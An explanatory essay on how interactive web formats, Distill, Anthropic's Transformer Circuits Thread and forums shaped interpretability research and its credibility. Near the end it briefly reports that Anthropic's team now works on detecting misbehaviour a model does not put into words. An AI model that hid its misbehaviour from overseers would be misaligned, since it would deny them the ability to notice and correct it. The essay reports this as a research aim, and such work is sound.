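# How interactive publication formats shaped the culture and credibility of interpretability research

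## What interpretability researchers publish, and how a claim can be checked

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image classifiers. Its "mechanistic" branch tries to identify the internal steps that produce a particular behaviour. Since the mid-2010s, much of this work has been published as interactive articles, which are web pages with figures the reader can operate. Research groups often post them on their own sites, without review by a journal or conference. These pages can hold far more data than a printed paper, and readers can click through it as they choose. Whether that gives readers better grounds for believing a result depends partly on factors other than page design, such as who has access to the network and whether anyone else has tried the experiment.

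### From neurons to attribution graphs

A neural network turns numbers representing pixels or words into a prediction by passing them through a series of layers that do simple arithmetic. A language model's prediction is a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The layers contain units called neurons, and the number a neuron produces for a given input is its activation. The strengths of the connections between neurons are the model's parameters, or weights. Training sets the weights automatically, so programmers can't say in advance what a given neuron is for.

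Anyone with a model's weights can see every number the model computes. Researchers can record every neuron, silence or stimulate it, and watch how the network responds, as Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains in *Decomposing language models into understandable components*. The recordings are hard to interpret. For example, researchers looking for where a model registers that a sentence is about Dallas usually won't find a single neuron for Dallas. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. One explanation, which Bereska and Gavves (2024) review in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it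 has neurons by giving each concept its own overlapping combination of neurons.

A feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons that is taken to stand for a concept. A Dallas feature would be a pattern that appears when the text is about Dallas and is mostly absent otherwise. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature" sometimes means the pattern inside the network and sometimes the thing in the world that the pattern represents. Researchers can measure the pattern, but the claim that it represents Dallas, and not Texan cities in general, is an interpretation.

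The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network. It takes the main network's activations $x$, rewrites them as a long list of feature activations $f_i(x)$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original from that list:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in a space with one axis per neuron, and $b$ is a constant offset. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and the total amount of feature activity. The second penalty forces the network to use few features at a time. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a one-layer model with 512 neurons, training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of its activity.

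That procedure doesn't name the features. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that researchers usually run a large body of text through the model, collect passages that activate the feature at various strengths, and have a person or another language model write a description. "Dallas" is a label of this kind. They note that how best to evaluate such labels is still an open question. A feature browser is a web tool that lets anyone look up a feature and read the passages its label is based on. Neuronpedia, a public feature browser, lets users search more than 50 million features and similar directions.

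Researchers who study image networks also use feature visualization. They start from something like random noise and adjust the pixels step by step until a chosen neuron or feature activates strongly. For a unit that responds to the Dallas skyline, the result might be a dreamlike jumble of towers. The image is synthetic and need not appear in the training data.

A feature alone does not explain how the network uses it, so researchers look for a circuit, a set of connected parts said to carry out a particular computation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats a circuit as a small graph whose nodes are neurons or features and whose edges are causal influences, and scores it on faithfulness and completeness. Faithfulness measures how well the behaviour survives when the experimenter replaces each activation outside the circuit with its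 average. Completeness measures how much of the behaviour remains when the experimenter replaces the activations inside the circuit instead. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

An attribution graph shows which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. The best-known example is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then looked up the capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. To find out, the researchers built a replacement model in which 30 million learned features stand in for the neurons. They traced which active features strengthened or weakened others, removed the weak links,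 and sorted the remaining features by hand into labelled groups. In the resulting graph, Dallas leads to Texas, and Texas and "capital" together lead to Austin. The graph also shows some shortcut reasoning that skips the Texas step.

The graph describes a stand-in for the model, so the researchers treat it as a hypothesis, which they tested on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, it answered "Sacramento". These interventions are stronger evidence than the features' labels. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about features on a six-level scale, from a feature's presence in the network to an explanation of the network's computation. Claims near the top of the scale require altering the feature and measuring what changes,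 because a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well.

### Where the results appear

In most sciences, a finding becomes official when a journal accepts it. Machine learning relies more on conferences, but in both cases outside specialists read the submission and recommend for or against it. A preprint is a manuscript that its authors post on a public server, usually before any such review. Workshops are smaller meetings, often attached to a conference, that take shorter or less finished papers and tend to review them more lightly. A laboratory can also publish on its own site, where it sets its own standard. On discussion forums, anyone with an account can post, and readers criticize the work afterwards in the comments.

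Sparse autoencoders reached the public by several of these routes within a few weeks. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* as a preprint in September 2023 and published it in 2024 at ICLR, one of the field's main conferences. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published their work on the same method on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's own research site, with thousands of features for readers to browse. Anthropic added a shorter companion post for general readers, and much the same text appeared on the forum LessWrong under the title *Towards Monosemanticity*. Both groups had good reason to believe they had found something, but their publications differed in who reviewed the work beforehand and what readers could do with it afterwards.

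A single site can also host both early results and full papers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) appear under the same Transformer Circuits heading as the long papers, but the team asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's preliminary remarks at a lab meeting. Someone who follows a link straight to one figure could easily miss that request.

### Four questions about a claim

People who call a finding open or transparent may mean any of four things. They may mean that a reader can inspect the evidence, or that an outsider can reproduce the result by running the original code on the original model and data. They may also mean that someone can replicate the result by testing the same claim with a new implementation, new data or another model, or that a reader can tell who checked the work before publication. A finding often meets some of these conditions but not others, as the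 Dallas experiment shows.

Interactive papers let readers inspect more of the evidence than most conventional papers do. Lindsey and colleagues supply the interactive graph viewer that their own team uses, so a reader can follow the links and judge whether the passages behind a feature labeled "Texas" really are about Texas. But readers can inspect only what the researchers computed and chose to show. The team writes that its graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and that the published cases are successes.

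Whether other researchers can reproduce a result depends on their access to the model. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) define a closed model as one that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. The developer of an open-weight model provides the complete weights, a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. Michaelov and colleagues consider closed models insufficient for mechanistic work and open-weight models only sometimes sufficient, because some questions also require the training data or the training code.

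Only Anthropic can currently repeat the Texas demonstration on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because outsiders have no access to the model's internals. An outsider could once have typed in the prompt and confirmed that the answer was Austin, but could not have looked for the Texas features or suppressed them. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired the model on 19 February 2026 on the platforms it operates. Requests to the model now fail there, so outsiders can no longer use those platforms to check even the answer. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access among the downsides of retirement. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again at some point.

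Results about Claude 3.5 Haiku are hard to reproduce because its weights are not public, and a plain PDF would be just as hard to reproduce as an interactive page. Interactive results about an open-weight model can be easy to reproduce. Neuronpedia, for example, displays a Dallas graph for Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. Google DeepMind (2024) had already released hundreds of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 family, and in May 2025 Anthropic released code for computing attribution graphs on Gemma and Llama models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Readers can therefore compute a Dallas graph themselves and alter its features, though not on the model where Lindsey and colleagues first used the method.

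Open weights are enough to rerun an analysis of a finished model. But according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), nobody can repeat the training from start to finish without the underlying datasets and code. Weights are therefore probably enough to check a claim that a model has a Texas feature, but probably not a claim about how the model came to have one.

When a result cannot be reproduced, researchers can still try to replicate it. In a peer-reviewed ICML paper, Arora and colleagues put 50 state-capital questions to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and traced circuits through its ordinary neurons, without using learned features. On the Dallas question they found 257 influential neurons, hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups that match the categories of the original. Suppressing the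 Texas group made the model name capitals of other states, but manipulating the "state" group did not change the top answer. The group labels are also imprecise. Of the two neurons in the Dallas group, one has a description that mentions mainly Houston, and the other's description covers various places in Texas.

This is decent evidence that language models can answer such questions by way of an intermediate step. It is weaker evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku, since two models can solve the same problem differently. For the same reason, a failure on Llama would not have refuted the original claim. How much a replication supports a claim depends on what has to match between the models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which parts of two models might correspond. They might perform the same function, sit at similar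 depths, emerge at similar points in training, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy corresponding regions of the space of weights. Trott tested two of these on a simple component that attends to the preceding token, using nine differently initialised copies of each of four model sizes. The component emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps in nearly all of them, but its position varied a good deal more. A replicator who requires the same part to appear in the same place may therefore reject a claim that is true as intended.

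When a conference accepts a paper, readers know that outside specialists read it and that the organisers were satisfied, but they usually don't know who the specialists were. Lindsey and colleagues instead used their acknowledgments to name more than 30 people who reviewed an early version, including some Anthropic staff and outsiders such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The list does not record what these reviewers objected to or whether the revisions satisfied them. Neither conference acceptance nor a list of named reviewers shows that anyone reran the experiments.

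### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Several kinds of evidence bear on how interactive publishing affected the field, and each has limits. Founding documents, such as the opening editorial of the web journal Distill, record what people hoped the format would do, not whether it did. Accounts by community members are good on habits and motives, though the writers usually have a stake in the story. Experiments on readers can isolate how a display affects understanding or confidence, but they generally use tasks much simpler than judging a research article. Controlled tests of the displays check whether a picture or a list of examples tracks anything real. The most informative tests include a null control, which repeats the analysis where the claimed structure should be absent, for instance on an untrained network. These tests don't show whether any actual reader was misled. Outside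 replications and challenges bear directly on particular claims, but researchers choose which claims to test, so the proportion that fail is not an error rate for the field. Following one release closely shows the order in which checks happened, though the case may not be typical. Comparing a paper with its publicity shows where the wording changed, but not what the public took from it. Nearly all of this evidence is also hard to interpret because interactive articles spread in the same years as closed models, wealthy laboratories and the AI safety movement, often through the same few organisations. Differences between self-published web articles and conference papers may therefore owe as much to any of those as to the format.

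## From the Distill journal to self-published research threads

In 2015 Google engineers published the DeepDream images, which they made by repeatedly adjusting a picture to strengthen whatever a vision network had detected in it. Dog faces and pagodas appeared in pictures of clouds. According to *Zoom In*, the essay that opened a later series on vision networks, these images sparked great excitement about what such networks contain. Around the same time, a few researchers began to explain neural networks in long web essays with interactive diagrams. In 2016, for example, Chris Olah and Shan Carter of Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, published an essay in which readers could watch a network with an external memory move its attention from one stored value to another.

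Essays like this brought little academic credit, so authors who wanted it often had to write a second, conventional paper about the same work. Distill's editors deplore this duplication in *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*.

### A journal for articles that readers can operate

Olah and Carter launched the journal Distill on 20 March 2017 to win this kind of work proper recognition. Their launch post, also titled *Distill* (Carter and Olah, 2017), announced a research journal, prizes for outstanding work and software for making interactive articles. OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research, a research group attached to the start-up investor Y Combinator, backed the project. According to OpenAI's *Distill* (2017), one OpenAI staff member joined the steering committee and another helped fund the prizes.

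Nielsen (2017), a member of the steering committee, gave the boldest account of the plan in his own launch post, also titled *Distill*. He described an ideal article in which readers could change a model, test a hypothesis and see the result at once, and he thought people might one day do original research inside such an article. The articles available at launch were more modest. They explained existing methods, such as a technique for plotting high-dimensional data, and let readers adjust the settings.

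The founders expected institutions to take web articles seriously once a proper journal published them, so Distill acquired the usual features of a journal, including a serial number, permanent identifiers, a listing in Google Scholar and peer review. More unusually, its peer review took place on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and log problems as "issues". Under its submission rules, authors kept each article in a GitHub repository, and reviewers raised their objections as issues. When an article was published, the editors made its whole repository public, including the reviews. Authors could keep the repositories of unpublished articles private.

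Reviewers judged whether an article advanced the field's discussion, how well it communicated and whether it was scientifically honest, which included checking that the broad description of the work matched the results. After publication, anyone could open a new issue, and the editors could show a serious one in the article's margin if the author left it unanswered. Readers of a Distill article could therefore see what reviewers had objected to and what the authors had changed, which an acceptance notice or a list of names in the acknowledgments doesn't show. According to the journal's log of policy changes, reviewers handled the earliest articles informally, before any official policy existed.

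The best early figures on Distill's effects come from the editors' report on their first year or so (Distill, 2018). The journal had more than a million readers and 2.9 million views, and its 12 papers averaged 23 citations each. Several articles linked to notebooks, documents that run code in the browser, so that readers could regenerate a diagram or alter the experiment behind it within minutes. More than 6,000 readers opened one, about 3% of those who viewed the articles with such links.

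About 97% of readers never opened a notebook, and opening one is not the same as testing a claim. Still, 6,000 is a large number of people to open someone else's code. The editors had no comparable count for ordinary papers, so nobody can say how much of the interest came from the format rather than the topics or the authors' reputations.

The prize went less well. Under Distill's published terms, it had a $125,000 endowment, and a committee would give awards of about $10,000 every year from 2018. By August 2018 the organisers had received 59 submissions, some of them lecture series many hours long, but had awarded nothing. They blamed perfectionism and the lack of any procedure for judging lectures. Good Ventures' *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* records a $25,000 grant from the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, under its programme on potential risks from advanced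 AI. Though the grant was small, it means that money from the AI safety movement supported this style of publication from the month of its launch.

Critics questioned whether the journal was independent. Carter and Olah had called it an independent organisation, and Mohamed and King (2017) of DeepMind also called it independent in their launch statement, a post titled *Distill*. The publishing executive Kent Anderson disputed this in The Scholarly Kitchen (*Has Google Become a Journal Publisher*, 2018). He could find no record of a separate legal entity, Google owned the web domain, and 21 of 26 authors worked for Google. He was tempted to dismiss Distill as "a corporate vanity journal". When a commenter pointed out that IBM and Bell Labs had also run house journals, he replied that those had carried their owners' names.

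Some of Anderson's evidence is weaker than it looks. He wrote that 12 of the 26 authors had been editors, but he apparently counted authorships rather than people. The 12 are three people with six, five and one articles, which makes the circle of contributors even smaller than he suggested. He also doubted that a prize could be fair when editors had written so many of the papers, but the prize's terms kept it legally separate from the journal and gave the journal's articles no preference. Anderson also had an interest in the matter. On downes.ca, Stephen Downes called The Scholarly Kitchen largely an advocacy blog for publishers and argued that its real objection to Distill was that people already took the journal seriously.

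The central complaint was still fair, and the editors partly conceded it two months later. They wrote that social ties within a small community created many potential conflicts of interest, and that they often had to bring in an outsider to handle a paper. New rules required the journal to assign such papers to an "acting editor" at arm's length from the authors and to publish that editor's name with the article.

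### The 2019 discussion article

Distill's most ambitious attempt at public criticism concerned a paper that it hadn't published. On 6 May 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues posted a preprint called *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so slightly that people see no difference, although a classifier now gets it wrong. Many researchers regarded these errors as flaws that better training would remove. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that classifiers were picking up real patterns in the data that help to predict the label but that people can't perceive. They called these patterns "non-robust features". (A feature in this sense belongs to the image, not to the inside of the network.)

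For the main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", the researchers altered each training image slightly so that a classifier took it for another class, then relabelled it with that wrong class. To a person, the new dataset looked mislabelled. A fresh model trained on it still did well on ordinary images with correct labels, so the invisible alterations must have carried useful information.

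The editors invited comments, passed them to the original authors for reply and published the exchange three months later as *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). It contains six comments, and some respondents spent weeks on theirs. No attempted replication failed. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who had both started out sceptical, wrote their own versions of the main experiment and got it to work.

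The comments also narrowed the claim. In one version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues had picked each wrong label at random. Goh suspected that the alterations then carried faint traces of ordinary, visible cues, which would explain the result without any hidden patterns. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) attributed at least 23.5 points of the new model's 88% accuracy to such cues. That is more than a quarter of the accuracy, but the editors wrote in their summary that the effect contributed "a little bit". In the other version, each class had a fixed wrong label, so visible cues would mislead the new model, and Goh found no evidence of the problem.

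Nakkiran (2019) objected to the claim in the original paper's title. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, he built adversarial examples that taught a new model nothing about ordinary images, so at least some adversarial examples are plain defects in the classifier. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, they listed "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they had never meant to make and promised to say so in the paper, though they had given readers reason to misunderstand by the title they chose.

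This is the best evidence from the Distill years that public commentary can improve a claim. It is not evidence about interactive figures, because the paper was an ordinary PDF. The editors said it helped that Ilyas and colleagues had released their code, models and datasets. The editors had also chosen a paper that people were already arguing about, and they recruited some researchers to respond because they were already working on the results. An obscure paper would probably not have attracted weeks of unpaid work.

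### The Circuits thread

In March 2020 Distill began the Circuits thread, a series meant to include criticism alongside its findings. The aim was to explain InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons, neuron by neuron. A finding about one family of neurons is too small for a normal machine learning paper, so the organisers invited short linked articles. One sorted all the neurons in the first five layers into groups. Another worked out an algorithm from the network's weights and rebuilt it in a hand-made network.

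The thread relaxed several of the journal's rules. On its front page, Distill asked readers to treat the contents as "early stage exploratory research". Anyone could join the discussion and propose an article in an open channel on Slack, a group chat service. The people who had already written for the thread decided whether to include it, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. This process was quick and left the decision to people who knew the subject, but they were also the people most likely to share the thread's assumptions.

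The organisers planned to balance this with critical comments from experts in neighbouring fields. The front page mentions these comments twice, but it lists nine articles and no separate commentary. There seems to have been less criticism than planned, although some may have appeared within articles or on Slack. The organisers had called threads an experiment that might be great or terrible, and planned to try two before deciding.

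### Why Distill stopped

The last articles in the thread appeared in April 2021. On 2 July the editors announced a one-year break, which has since become indefinite. They begin their explanation, Distill (2021), by saying that they no longer believed the theory behind the journal. They now thought that open-minded institutions would take a good web article seriously wherever it appeared, and that a journal like theirs would not sway conservative ones. They also thought that authors were held back by the effort each article took and the rare combination of scientific and design skill it required, rather than by the lack of a venue.

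The immediate problem was that several of the editors, who were volunteers with full-time research jobs, had burned out. They attributed this partly to conflicting goals and partly to standards they could not meet.

Distill's editors spent more than 50 hours improving the diagrams and prose of some early articles, about as much work as writing a short article of their own. In 2018 they put the range at 20 to 80 hours per article and dropped mentoring from the official review process. In 2021 each article still needed a lot of their time, and reviews had become slow.

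Editors also had to decide whether to reject papers they had spent weeks helping to improve, which was hard for both editor and author. Sometimes an editor contributed enough to merit co-authorship, and authors offered it. Accepting would have credited the editor fairly, but the editor would then have been judging a paper that was partly their own.

Articles by editors revived the 2018 complaint. Few people wanted to write in Distill's style, and many of those who did were its editors. The editors thought their articles were among the good things about Distill, but they had held several back to avoid looking corrupt. They concluded that the journal's structure was probably wrong if it made useful work look improper.

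The editors' last reason was that they expected most research to end up self-published, perhaps with forms of review that don't depend on a publisher. They argued that authors who ask colleagues for comments get faster and more constructive feedback than a journal provides, because the authors want to move quickly and the colleagues want to help. They also doubted that ordinary peer review catches many errors, a question researchers have since collected data on. They preferred to focus effort on important or disputed papers, as in the 2019 discussion.

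The argument is persuasive on speed and helpfulness but less so on credibility. Authors who choose their own reviewers will tend to choose friendly ones, and an unconvinced colleague can't stop publication. The editors acknowledged that journal review can protect readers from results that don't reproduce and push rival groups to answer each other. But they did not explain who would do that job for a self-published article that nobody had singled out as important.

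The editors did not suggest in the announcement that interactive articles had failed or were incompatible with review. They directed authors to VISxAI, a workshop on visual explanations of AI, as one place to submit them. Since then, ICLR has run a track for reviewed blog posts, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has opened its review process to submissions in web form. A laboratory that publishes interactive research without outside review therefore does so by choice, not because the format requires it.

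### The Transformer Circuits Thread

In December 2021 Anthropic opened its own research site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, aiming to do for language models what the Circuits thread had tried to do for InceptionV1. Olah was among the authors, and Carter later joined the team. On the site's front page, the team writes that it would previously have submitted to Distill but made a website because the journal was on hiatus. It was following the example of the researcher David Ha, whom the Distill editors had also held up as a model.

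Ha's sites were standalone, however, which is partly why the editors had recommended them. A page that belongs to no particular laboratory lets people from several institutions publish together without giving one of them the credit. Anthropic publishes its thread under the company's name. This resolves Anderson's old complaint about labelling, since nobody could mistake the owner, but it means the thread is not a neutral venue. The front page also describes no equivalent of the acting editor or the public review log.

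The first batch included a long paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, along with exercises, two descriptions of software tools and a set of recorded talks. The site labelled items as papers, notes or videos. *Transformer Circuits*, a forum post about the launch, called the combination "interestingly novel", and its writer had watched every video. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuit Videos* warns that the thinking in the talks is very rough and "errors are very possible", and compares them to early results presented at a research group meeting.

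In May 2023 the team started *Circuits Updates*, a series of collected short notes. In the instalments from April 2024, August 2025 and October 2026, the team repeats that comparison, asking readers to treat the results like remarks at a lab meeting. It says it publishes the notes because some describe work that may become a paper and others make points too minor for one.

The April 2024 instalment includes a job advertisement, a revised recipe for training sparse autoencoders, an unsolved problem, summaries of work by other groups and a short essay on caloric, the imaginary fluid that scientists once used to explain heat. The recipe would have been immediately useful to anyone training an autoencoder, but the writers admit that they hadn't tested every decision in it, so parts of it were probably unnecessary. A conference reviewer might well have rejected it. Without an outlet for notes,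 outsiders would have had to wait for a full paper or rediscover the improvements themselves.

The same instalment also includes an experiment testing whether a model uses the features that an autoencoder finds, or whether those features only make sense to people. This is one of the central questions about the method. The team switched features off or doubled them in a four-layer model, and compared the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from other changes of similar size. The features mattered more than chance would predict, though the team called the result preliminary.

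The lab-meeting request shows how the team wants people to read the notes, but finding out whether they do would take a study of how later papers cite them. There is some reason to doubt it, since everyone at a real lab meeting knows the speaker and can interrupt. In the same instalment, Anthropic also estimated that mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions, 17 of them on its own team. Because the team made up about a third of the field by that estimate, its remarks are likely to carry weight even when it introduces them modestly.

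RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the site's announcements, lists 54 items between December 2021 and 6 July 2026, not counting a link to the original Distill thread. Nineteen of them are *Circuits Updates*. Anthropic has called these monthly, but 19 instalments in a little over three years is about one every two months, with a half-year gap between November 2025 and the end of May 2026. Many of the other items are also short or provisional, with descriptions such as "a preliminary note". Full papers get most of the attention but are a minority of what the thread publishes.

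The notes have changed as other outlets have appeared. The October 2026 instalment has a single entry, a few paragraphs on an improved tool for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Anthropic sends readers to a longer post on the forum LessWrong for the details, and links to the code and to an interactive Neuronpedia demo that runs on a Qwen model rather than Claude. Readers can do more to check this short note than many of the thread's long papers, because the method comes with a model they can access.

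Later posts in a thread can also follow up on questions left open by earlier ones. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) took up a suggestion from the 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The earlier researchers had noticed that many apparent connections between features never had an effect, and guessed that these were side effects of superposition. Turner and colleagues note that there was no further evidence for this guess, and they trained a one-layer model small enough to examine such connections directly. Publishing a series on one site makes such follow-ups easy to publish and find, though a journal would also have allowed this one.

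Larger revisions have come from outside the company. Nick Cammarata, who wrote for the original Circuits thread and helped draft Distill's closing announcement, now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. His self-published essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that he and much of the field misread the early evidence from InceptionV1, and that its muddled neurons had mostly ordinary, fixable causes. He presents the essay as informal and its argument as a working hypothesis, much as the thread presented its own articles in 2020. By his account, the thread's early reading had "convinced much of the field", so labelling it exploratory did not keep people from building on it.

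The thread's subject matter has also changed, for reasons that have little to do with publishing. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's team had spent the past year turning away from its long-term goal of fully understanding how models work. It now puts more effort into research that could help AI safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words. Lindsey also listed a growing need to explain the causes of such misbehaviour to the public. The site, which began as a substitute for a journal, now reports on Anthropic's own products and their failures, so readers have more reason to ask who outside the company has checked the work.

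## Forums, academic venues and the value of peer review

Others besides Anthropic published outside the academic system. Until mid-2023, most research called mechanistic interpretability appeared on blogs or on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites popular with people who worry about advanced AI. Some circulated only on the chat services Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Little of it appeared on a preprint server or at a conference. Over the same period, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, were studying the insides of language models and publishing at peer-reviewed venues. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) tell the history of both communities and argue that the two had much the same goals and methods, and that the mechanistic interpretability community often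 repeated the NLP community's earlier work.

### Two communities with one subject

NLP researchers were publishing focused analyses of neural language models by 2016. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which quickly became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 the ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference.

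The mechanistic community began with image models, and Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that its approach was new there. Researchers usually explained image classifiers with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a prediction. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the Circuits work from these maps. But when his group turned to language models in 2021, other researchers were already tracing behaviour to particular neurons, layers and attention patterns, sometimes with causal experiments.

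Many of the people who followed came from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning. They often believed that language models might threaten human survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. The MATS training programme became a common way into the field, and charities linked to the effective altruism movement gave millions of dollars in grants. By this account, the communities differed mainly in whom their members knew and why they had joined. The choice of forums over conferences followed from these differences and had little to do with interactive figures.

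The split also muddled the field's vocabulary. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use:

- a narrow technical one, for research that identifies the causal mechanisms inside a network that turn inputs into outputs;
- a broad technical one, for any research that describes a model's internals;
- a narrow cultural one, for any research from the mechanistic interpretability community;
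- a broad cultural one, for all interpretability research, especially on language models.

Under the narrow cultural meaning of "mechanistic", whether a paper counts depends on who wrote it. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the community, avoided a strict definition and wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic but excluded the paper he credited with the technique, which used it to edit facts in a language model. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and see what changes. Two other groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020, two years before that paper.

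Probing is the most instructive case of rediscovery. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to test whether it can predict some property, such as a word's part of speech. NLP researchers used probes heavily from 2016. By 2019 they had found that many probes appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, so a probe's success might be weak evidence of what the model had learned. They responded with baselines and simpler probes. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that newer methods, including sparse autoencoders, have many of the same problems. In 2023 the NLP researcher Jacob Andreas joked on Twitter that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Newcomers who didn't know this literature failed to credit it, and they also missed a lesson about null controls that earlier researchers had already learned.

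Sparse autoencoders also have a long history. NLP researchers had published on sparse representations since at least 2018, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces the idea to work on sparse coding from 1996. However, Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Anthropic's work on induction heads with going beyond earlier research rather than only rediscovering it. Induction heads are components that continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after "ABABA". Earlier studies had described single attention heads, while Anthropic explained how pairs of them work together.

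This history comes from two researchers who had published in the NLP tradition they describe, and much of their evidence for the clash consists of tweets by NLP researchers. They did not count how often mechanistic or NLP papers overlooked earlier work. They also sorted papers by their lead authors' networks and background, which makes a social divide easier to find. However, Olah and Nanda both discussed the paper with them, and Nanda had conceded at a 2023 panel that his community wasn't engaging with specialised NLP venues. The evidence shows that the split existed and that some rediscovery took place, but not how common rediscovery was.

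### What forums offer

Researchers had good reasons to post on forums, including speed. Authors who submitted to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, in late May 2021 heard the decision in late September. A forum post is public immediately, and its author needs no academic position. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) credit open forums and Discord servers with many of the field's advances, and note that its research takes fewer resources than work in many other fields.

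Forums also accept results that don't amount to a paper. Lan and colleagues list negative results, replications, partial results and small extensions, all of which help other people judge published work. Criticism is also easier to see on a forum. A hostile comment stays on the page under the claim it disputes, whereas in 2021 NeurIPS kept reviews of rejected papers private unless their authors chose to release them. Readers who later came across such a paper elsewhere would usually not learn what the reviewers had found wrong with it.

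The weakness of forum review is that nobody has to take part. In 2021 NeurIPS obtained at least three reviews for 99.7% of its submissions, whereas a forum post by an unknown author may get no informed reply. Useful criticism can also be hard to find later. Lan and colleagues point out that replies get lost in Discord servers and that forum and Twitter threads can be deleted. They propose a platform like LessWrong, but one that keeps replications and objections organised and attached to the claims they concern.

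### The argument over whether to publish

Some members of the safety community worried instead that too many people might read the work. Understanding how a network operates may help someone make it more powerful, so published findings might speed up AI development more than they helped make it safe.

*If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, a forum post from spring 2023, argued that successful interpretability research would produce serious improvements in AI capabilities before it did enough for safety, and that researchers would have to start working privately before that happened. They might still share results freely within a network of people from different organisations who had promised not to use them to build stronger systems. The writer supported interpretability research, guessed that it was not yet close to any dangerous insight, and acknowledged that secrecy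 would hinder the field's growth.

A few weeks later, Hobbhahn and Chan's post *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* recommended publishing low-risk work widely and showing the riskiest findings only to a few trusted people at first. It ranked outlets by effort and size of readership, placing LessWrong between a privately shared document and a public preprint, and noted that an unusually large share of LessWrong's readers cared about AI safety. For researchers who thought this way, part of a forum's appeal was that it reached fewer of the wrong people, which was nearly the opposite of what Distill's founders wanted from the web.

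The replies show how good forum discussion can be, and also what it lacks. One commenter argued that so few people worked on interpretability that publishing clearly helped it advance relative to AI capabilities. Another answered that current methods were harmless only because they didn't work well. In this view, a tool that showed how a game-playing network chooses its moves, clearly enough for a programmer to write the same algorithm by hand, would also help people build stronger systems. A third compared interpretability tools to open-source software, which improves because thousands of people use it and fix small things, and concluded that secrecy would do more harm than its supporters thought.

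The commenters had little data. In the discussion of the earlier post, one of them knew of only two papers in which interpretability had led to better language models, both from the same laboratory. Two others discussed odds for a bet on whether machine learning engineers would name any of Olah's articles among the ten most useful things to read.

Nobody knows how many results researchers held back for these reasons. Findings shared only with trusted colleagues are less credible because few people, and probably few sceptics, can check them.

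### How much peer review catches

Unlike most of the forum posts, the NLP papers had been peer reviewed. How much that matters depends on what peer review achieves, and NeurIPS has tested its own process twice.

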